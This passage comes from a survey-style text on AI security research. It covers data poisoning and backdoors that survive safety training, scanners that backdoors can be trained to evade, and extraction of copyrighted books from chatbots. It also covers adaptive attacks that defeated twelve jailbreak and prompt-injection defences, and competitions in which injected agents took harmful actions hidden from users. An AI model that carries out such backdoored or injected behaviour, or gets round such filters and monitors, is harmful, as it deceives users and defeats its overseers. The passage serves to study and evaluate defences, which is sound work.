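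The amount of poison was far greater than in the 2025 experiment, as 0.1% is about 500,000 documents by the study's own counts. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not test this. The two studies suggest that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but that a harmful one that reliably survives post-training may take many thousands.

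The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. In the agent experiment, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% for the two larger ones, all trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The behaviours differ so much that neither result predicts what would happen in a frontier model.

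Ordinary tests would not reveal the agent backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how a model's general quality declines as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, grows. If the loss curve is smooth around its minimum, the damage should be proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their experiments instead found a power law with a non-integer exponent, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the training data. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor attacks do, and did not measure hidden behaviour.

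### Poisoned images as attack and protection

A trigger in the prompt can make an image generator draw something an attacker chose. Lukas Struppek and colleagues showed in 2022 that changing the text encoder alone was enough. A single look-alike character from another alphabet then changed the encoding of the whole prompt, while the rest of the generator worked as usual.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data could be enough to plant a backdoor in models that generate both text and images token by token. Scanning prompts offered little protection. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts that contained a look-alike character, but the scanners missed nearly all prompts whose trigger was an added word.

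Artists have used the same techniques to protect their work. Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023, slightly alters a painting so that an image encoder represents it as having a different style. A generator fine-tuned on the altered pictures then learns the wrong style. Nightshade, released by the same group in 2024, is designed to damage the generator itself. For example, it can alter a picture of a dog so that an encoder extracts the features of a cat, while the caption remains "dog". In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL.

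Other researchers published countermeasures to each tool within about a year and a half. Robert Hönig and colleagues found in 2024 that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with another model, could defeat Glaze and similar tools. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed much of the alteration.

Artists are at a lasting disadvantage here, as Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 about altered photographs of faces. An artist has to choose the alteration before publishing the picture and cannot update copies that others have saved, so a developer can keep those copies until a countermeasure appears. The tools may still deter developers who don't bother to clean their data, but they cannot guarantee lasting protection.

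### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised an example if its weights contain enough information to reproduce it closely. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. A model may have memorised a text even if an extraction attempt fails, because a different prompt might succeed. Membership inference means trying to determine only whether a particular example was in the training data. Even this can reveal a secret, such as a person's diagnosis if the dataset contains only patients with a certain disease.

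The usual extraction test for language models takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. This allows comparisons between models, but it misses near-copies and text that the model would reproduce only from a different prompt.

### Copied images and repeated data

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that image generators can reproduce individual training images. They selected the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, which were the most likely to be copied, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. About a hundred training images reappeared almost unchanged. This is a tiny share, but some of them were photographs of identifiable people.

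Generators are more likely to copy duplicated training images because each copy adds to the training loss. If one photograph appears 100 times with the same caption, the generator can lower its loss most for that caption by reproducing the photograph. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that generators copied duplicated images considerably less when each copy had a different caption. Longer training increased copying, and the images that generators memorised without duplication tended to be simple.

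Repetition has a similar effect on language models. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

Many video generators start as image generators that developers then train on video, so they can copy from both the image and the video training data. According to *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), relying on the original image generator can reduce the copying of training videos, but the system may then reproduce the image generator's training pictures. A test that searches only the video data would miss these copies.

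Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a few pictures of one person or style also creates a risk that the model will copy them. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how to recover training pictures from such models when their weights are public. Protections that act only during generation do not help here.

### Whole books from commercial models

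Safeguards in commercial chatbots do not always prevent the extraction of training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched a book almost word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers did not need a jailbreak for Gemini or Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

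These are the best results for each model, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. Famous books are probably easier to extract because websites quote them often, although nobody outside the companies can count the copies in the training data.

The results matter for copyright cases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two American judges noted that the writers suing AI companies had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court found that both the reproduced text and the copy stored in a model's weights can infringe copyright, and that ruling went to appeal.

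### Membership tests that mostly detect dates

A simple membership test calculates the model's loss on a text and concludes that the text was in the training data if

L(x) < τ

where τ is a threshold. Better tests adjust τ for each text, because a nursery rhyme has a lower loss than a tax form even if the model has seen neither. To evaluate such a test, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and comparable texts that were not. Developers rarely disclose their data, so researchers often use web pages published before the model's training as members and later pages as non-members.

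A program can tell such groups apart without using the model, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed for eight published test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of the members, while wrongly flagging 5% of the other texts. The best published attack identified 43.2%, and a classifier that used only which words occurred in the text identified 94.7%.

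The table gives the share of members identified in five of the test sets.

| Test set | False alarms | Best published attack | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier ones against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI, captioned images | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

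Even a one-month gap between the two groups leaves clues to which is which. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" as those from February, because OpenAI released the model in March. In LAION-MI, foreign captions were translated into English to make the two groups match, but a few stray Cyrillic letters still showed which group some captions came from.

Das and colleagues show that these test sets cannot establish whether the published attacks detect anything about membership. A fair test splits one collection at random before training and trains the model on only one part. When Michael Duan and colleagues used such splits in 2024, most attacks on language models barely beat chance. Publishers who want to show that a company used their books therefore need stronger evidence than an attack's good score on a test set like WikiMIA. A model that reproduces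 long passages from the books provides that evidence.

When a random split is impossible, researchers can run the same test on a model that never saw the data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this control for tabular models. If the test is right 80% of the time for the suspected model and 74% for the control, only the difference of 6 percentage points counts as evidence of membership.

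### Deduplication and provenance

Deduplication removes repeated examples before training, which also saves computation. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. The benefit was smaller in one image experiment by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted 986 training images after removing near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, compared with 1,280 before. Deduplication also does little against data poisoning. It did not affect the survival of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, since each was on a different page.

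Provenance checks record where data came from and whether it has changed. For every linked picture, a dataset can store a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. A developer who recomputes the hash after downloading will notice a replaced picture. But the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, and it cannot detect poison that was already there when someone compiled the dataset. Using trusted sources does not rule out poison either, because a respected newspaper's page may include comments from strangers.

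### Looking for triggers

If poisoned data gets into training, a developer can still try to find the backdoor's trigger in the finished model. This matters because standard safety training can leave a backdoor in place, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 with backdoors they had planted through fine-tuning.

Microsoft (2026) described a scanner that uses three signs to detect backdoored models. These models tend to reproduce parts of their poisoned training data, show unusual attention patterns on the trigger, and often respond even to a fragment of it. The scanner collects memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response.

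A looser trigger is harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, not a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that a model leaks its poisoned training data, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

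Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights to compare methods of recovering triggers. Searches that used gradients never found the planted trigger, only ordinary jailbreaks, since many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request. Testing candidates one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list with about 24,000 random tokens. A real defender would not have a list known to contain the trigger, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible triggers of just two tokens.

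Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this search by calculating a statistic directly from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. On two small models, the statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained new backdoors with a penalty on that statistic, it identified none, and the backdoors still worked every time. A scanner can therefore find a careless attacker's backdoor, but a clean result does not show that a model is safe.

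### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the outcome is almost equally likely with or without the example. The term δ, usually a tiny number, allows for rare exceptions. The definition also limits every possible membership test:

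members identified ≤ e^ε · false alarms + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most about 7.4% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the bound no longer rules out a test that identifies every member at the same false-alarm rate.

The standard training method limits and blurs each example's contribution. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, it uses

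g = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) multiplies each example's gradient gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), which shortens any gradient longer than C. It then adds random noise in proportion to C to hide whether a particular example was in the batch. The method most weakens what the model learns from rare examples, including facts that appear only once. It also needs very large batches so that the useful part of the gradient stands out from the noise.

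In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained from scratch with differential privacy, using ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation in the usual 50-token test, but the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee also weakens when an example is repeated, because k copies turn ε into kε. With ten copies and ε = 2, the factor rises from 7.4 to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which provides no protection. Developers therefore also need to deduplicate the data. For the same reason, the definition gives no useful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, although the noise may weaken a backdoor in practice.

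### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training data after a model has been trained, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their records. The only certain method is to retrain the model without the data. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining by dividing the data among several models and combining their answers. With 20 models, deleting one record means retraining only one of them, about 5% of the work. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes this a poor way to build a foundation model.

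Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished weights:

minimise L(retain) − λ · L(forget)

One way to make a model unlearn text is to raise its loss on that text while keeping the loss low on other text. As with concept erasure in image generators, the model may stop producing the material without losing the information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models treated with such methods kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, the share rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight that moves from 0.52 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5.

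Unlearning has not solved poisoning either. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that existing methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of data poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. A developer would also have to know which documents to remove.

Researchers often check unlearning with membership tests, but the results can reflect a text's date or style rather than whether the model was trained on it. A sound check compares the model after unlearning with one trained without the data, but this requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

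## How defences are tested and whether they are improving

Khilar's statistic identified part of the trigger in every ordinary backdoor, but in none of the backdoors trained to evade it. Defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial images can also fail against attacks designed to evade them, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the attacker in the test had studied it.

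### Attackers who know the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rule for testing defences of image classifiers. Researchers who propose a defence should assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, then try as hard as they can to defeat it with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a system works but not its secret key. A bank, for example, can publish its encryption algorithm as long as it keeps the key secret. A defence for a classifier may also rely on a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each query meets this standard, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the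 list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Existing attacks are a poor substitute for adaptive ones because researchers tuned them against older defences. Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A standard gradient attack then fails, but an attacker who understands the problem can use a different loss function or rely only on the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use.

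Random testing cannot replace an attacker who searches for failures directly. A few hundred typical inputs are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Even many unsuccessful attacks do not prove that no attack would work. Showing that requires a mathematical proof, as in randomised smoothing.

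The rule also restricts attackers, who must stay within the defence's stated threat model. An attack that changes pixels by 16/255 does not refute a claim about changes of up to 4/255, although it may show that the claim has little practical value.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this rule to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Such evaluations often use a fixed list of old attacks, or a general search program that has little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence.

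The test covered four types of defence. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some use a separate filter. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a small test task along with the suspicious text and checks whether the text distracts the model from the task. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs.

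| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | over 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | over 90% |
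| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Those supplied with a standard test for agents succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Knowledge of a defence can make attacks more successful. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when given information about how it worked.

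Nasr and colleagues found that people were better than an automated search at attacking language models. Their online competition had more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. For images, however, a simple gradient program finds harmful perturbations far more reliably than a person could. A developer can therefore run a strong standard attack on an image classifier, but has no equally reliable program for testing a chatbot.

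The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each test followed the defence's original evaluation, and those evaluations differed. The researchers also gave their attacks ample computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much harder it made an attack. They accept that filters can still block unsophisticated attackers.

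### Errors by the judge

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be wrong, and because an attack may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of the defence's. Let a be the true success rate, r the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured success rate is

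m = r · a + f · (1 − a)

If an evaluator correctly counts 90% of successful attacks (r) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f), a true success rate of 50% is measured as 47.5%. A true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, because nearly all the attacks failed and 5% of those failures were counted as successes. Wrongly counted failures therefore matter most for the most robust models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports f separately for this reason.

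A judge that treats every answer except a refusal as harmful overcounts successful attacks, because it includes confused and evasive replies. Phrase searches can also undercount them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that never succeeded on any model according to a phrase search, while another judge put its success rate as high as 43%. It also cites a test in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under fixed rules, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the figures were 64% and 36%.

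Judge models read the whole answer, but they disagree with people and with each other. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the best of four judges agreed with human labels 82% of the time, on a sample chosen to include many doubtful cases. Two judges in *MultiBreak* (2026) produced success rates about 30% apart for the same two models.

Automatic evaluators' error rates can also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automatic evaluators, which agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples. They missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% of those in computer security. If the true success rate were 30% in both subjects and the evaluators made no other errors, they would report about 20% for biology and 27% for computer security. The human labels could also be wrong, because the people who assigned them were experts in testing models, not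 in biology or the other subjects.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, an essay on the state of the field, that a judge can also overrate a defence that resembles it. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. An output filter that works the same way blocks those 80, so the judge finds no harmful answers even though 20 still reach the user.

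### A ranking that changed with the judge

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 250 harmful prompts each and scored the answers in two ways. A phrase search counted an answer as a successful attack if it had at least 50 characters and none of the listed refusal phrases. A judge model sorted the answers by content, including whether they were fully or partly harmful. The table gives the success rates in percent.

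| Model | Phrase search | Judge, fully or partly harmful | Judge, fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2 | 20.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model according to the phrase search but the second most robust according to the judge model's broader measure. Much of the difference arose because the phrase search recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote at least 49 of its refusals with curly ones. Those 49 answers account for 19.6 percentage points of its 40.8% score in the phrase search.

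The content judge is also an unreliable standard. It was Phi-4-14B, one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers as well as the others'. It was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm than the judge did.

The larger models tended to resist attacks better, with a correlation of −0.64 between model size and the attacks' success rate. With only seven models, a correlation this strong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), so the experiment does not settle whether size matters. All seven models are small and were released in 2024 or earlier.

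### Models that change between tests

Companies often update hosted models without notice, and may put filters around them that outsiders cannot see. Suppose an attack on a chatbot works 40% of the time in March and 10% of the time in June. The company may have improved the model's training, blocked that one attack or replaced the model. A researcher who added a defence in the meantime could wrongly credit it with the improvement. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the weights stay the same, but they usually lack the safeguards of a commercial product.

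### From one attempt to many

An average success rate per attempt, even if measured correctly, can understate how vulnerable a model is to a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. If the developer cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls below 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. The attacker therefore needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a serious obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand but a minor one if a program sends them.

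The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. If a model instead always answers one harmful request in 100 and always refuses the others, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times does not raise the chance of success. Attackers also learn from failures, which raises their chances, while a developer who notices the attempts can suspend the account or block the method.

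*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal this to the user in its final answer.

Participants made about 12,000 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% of them succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 30 on average. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

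Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of weaknesses to exploit. For three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. A successful attack did not always work again, even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of successful attacks worked when the researchers repeated them.

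### Why progress may have become harder

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences progressed slowly even when it dealt with small changes to images, and that language models have made its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this essay and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the two partly reflect the same researchers' views.

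Researchers testing an image classifier know the correct label and can limit how much an attacker may change the picture. Without that limit, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, which would change the correct answer. With a chatbot, instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. If a user pastes a dangerous text into a chatbot and asks for a copy, the output is harmful, but it reveals no meaningful weakness in the model.

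Training data has become harder to define too. A model can learn the plot of a *Harry Potter* novel from reviews without ever seeing the book, which blurs the difference between texts inside and outside the training data. Developers also want unlearning to remove whole topics, not only particular records, but a topic such as biological weapons overlaps with ordinary biology the model should keep.

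These problems make defences harder to build. Adversarial training for images works as well as it does because a program can find strong perturbations during training. Strong attacks on text are harder for a program to find, because text changes in whole tokens and gradients are a poor guide to which changes will work. The best attacks often come from people. Developers therefore train language models mainly on attacks they already know. They also cannot prove a guarantee like that of randomised smoothing, because there is no precise limit on what the attacker can do.

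Unreliable judges and changing products make defences hard to evaluate, and sometimes cost does too. Measuring the effect of poisoned pretraining data, for example, requires training one model with the poisoned data and another without it, which can cost millions of dollars at the scale of a leading model.

The argument applies less well to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, as Rando and colleagues partly acknowledge. Whether an agent sent an e-mail is a matter of fact, and a program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues designed. Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL also guarantees limits on what an agent can do, even when the model inside it follows an injected instruction. This principled defence was possible because they restricted the agent's actions instead of relying on the model to recognise every attack.

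### Replies to the pessimistic view

One reply is that the problems look harder because researchers have started to study realistic ones. Real attackers never had to keep their changes to each pixel within 8/255 of its range, and researchers could have set similarly artificial limits for language models, such as a fixed length for jailbreaks. This is a good reason to study unrestricted attacks, but it does not show that defences are improving. Rando and colleagues are mainly concerned that nobody can tell whether they are.

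Harmful outputs are hard to forbid because the same knowledge can take many forms, and harmless answers to separate questions can add up to a harmful one. Some researchers think that forbidding an output should nevertheless be simpler than classifying correctly, because a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat. Methods that check a model's activations for harm avoid some of the difficulty of forbidding outputs. Rando and colleagues doubt that these methods will last, because similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and the result for circuit breakers supports their doubts.

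Several imperfect safeguards might be enough in combination. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.25%. But an attacker can make the errors coincide by designing a prompt to pass both filters, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters did not stop their attacks. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but object that they are often too complex and secret for outsiders to test rigorously. Their objection is more to secrecy than to layering, since a company could give independent testers full details of its safeguards.

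Rando and colleagues think newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in how well models withstand the strongest attacks.

### Results of public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, using direct requests and planted instructions. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The 22 models came from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour they targeted.

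Those figures imply a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper gives an overall average of 12.7% per user session, which can contain several attempts. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks, not to a beginner.

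In the later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with those from spring 2025, because the later competition used only planted instructions and most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which would rarely be possible in practice, but they had only one turn to influence the agent.

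A comparison between two generations of one model is more direct. Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and these worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference may arise because participants had developed some of these attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro. The result shows that the newer model resists old attacks better, but not how well it would resist attacks developed against it.

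Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test set built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

Both competitions provide better evidence about how size and capability relate to robustness than the comparison of seven small models. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Across all 13 models, the relationship between capability and robustness was weak and could have been due to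 chance, so the developer's training methods seem to matter more.

Jailbreak tests from 2026 also show large differences between developers. In the experiment by Galisai and colleagues, unfamiliar wording worked much less often on Anthropic's models than on the average model. In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* reported that preliminary attacks had substantial success on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models used to check its evaluators.

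These results support the claim that some newer models are harder to attack. At the average rates in the later competition, an attacker would need about 17 times as many attempts to succeed once against Claude Opus 4.5 as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rando and colleagues give such gains little weight because attackers still succeed in the end. The gains matter when each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but they matter less for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages a day, where even a 0.5% success rate could mean several successful attacks if many of the messages are malicious.

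Any fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, so the organisers have repeated the later competition with new scenarios and models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week contest against agent software in commercial use. New rounds also help because the organisers share successful attacks with the models' developers. If a developer trains on those attacks, a later test that reuses them would overstate the model's robustness.

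### Small problems or broader tests

Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper exposes a real danger or tries to explain how attacks work. Showing that a product leaks private files is useful even without a formal definition of harm. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formally defined problems, like the one that the limit ε defined for images. They argue that if researchers cannot solve these, there is little hope of solving the larger ones.

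Ma and colleagues call for more comprehensive safety evaluations instead. Xu and colleagues, for example, use seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. These include whether an attack works on a second run and whether it works on other models. Xu and colleagues found that the additional measures often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

Broader tests are more useful to a company deciding whether to release a product, because users and attackers will not keep to one narrow task. But adding measures does not correct a faulty method of judging whether an attack succeeded. For example, if a phrase search mistakes refusals for jailbreaks, any measure of how consistently the attack works that uses those results will also be wrong.

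Researchers can check success exactly when a problem is small. They can therefore measure how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since Madry and colleagues' original model, but nobody can give a comparable figure for jailbreaks. However, solving one small problem may not help with another. Adversarially trained classifiers did badly on foggy images, and a chatbot that withstands every attack of 20 tokens might fail against one of 200.

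Tests of agents can combine some strengths of both approaches. The organisers can define exactly which text the attacker controls and use a program to check whether the agent took the forbidden action, while people can still invent any attack they like. Dziemian and colleagues came close to this, but 34 of their 41 scenarios still needed a judge model, mainly to decide whether the agent's answer had hidden the attack from the user.
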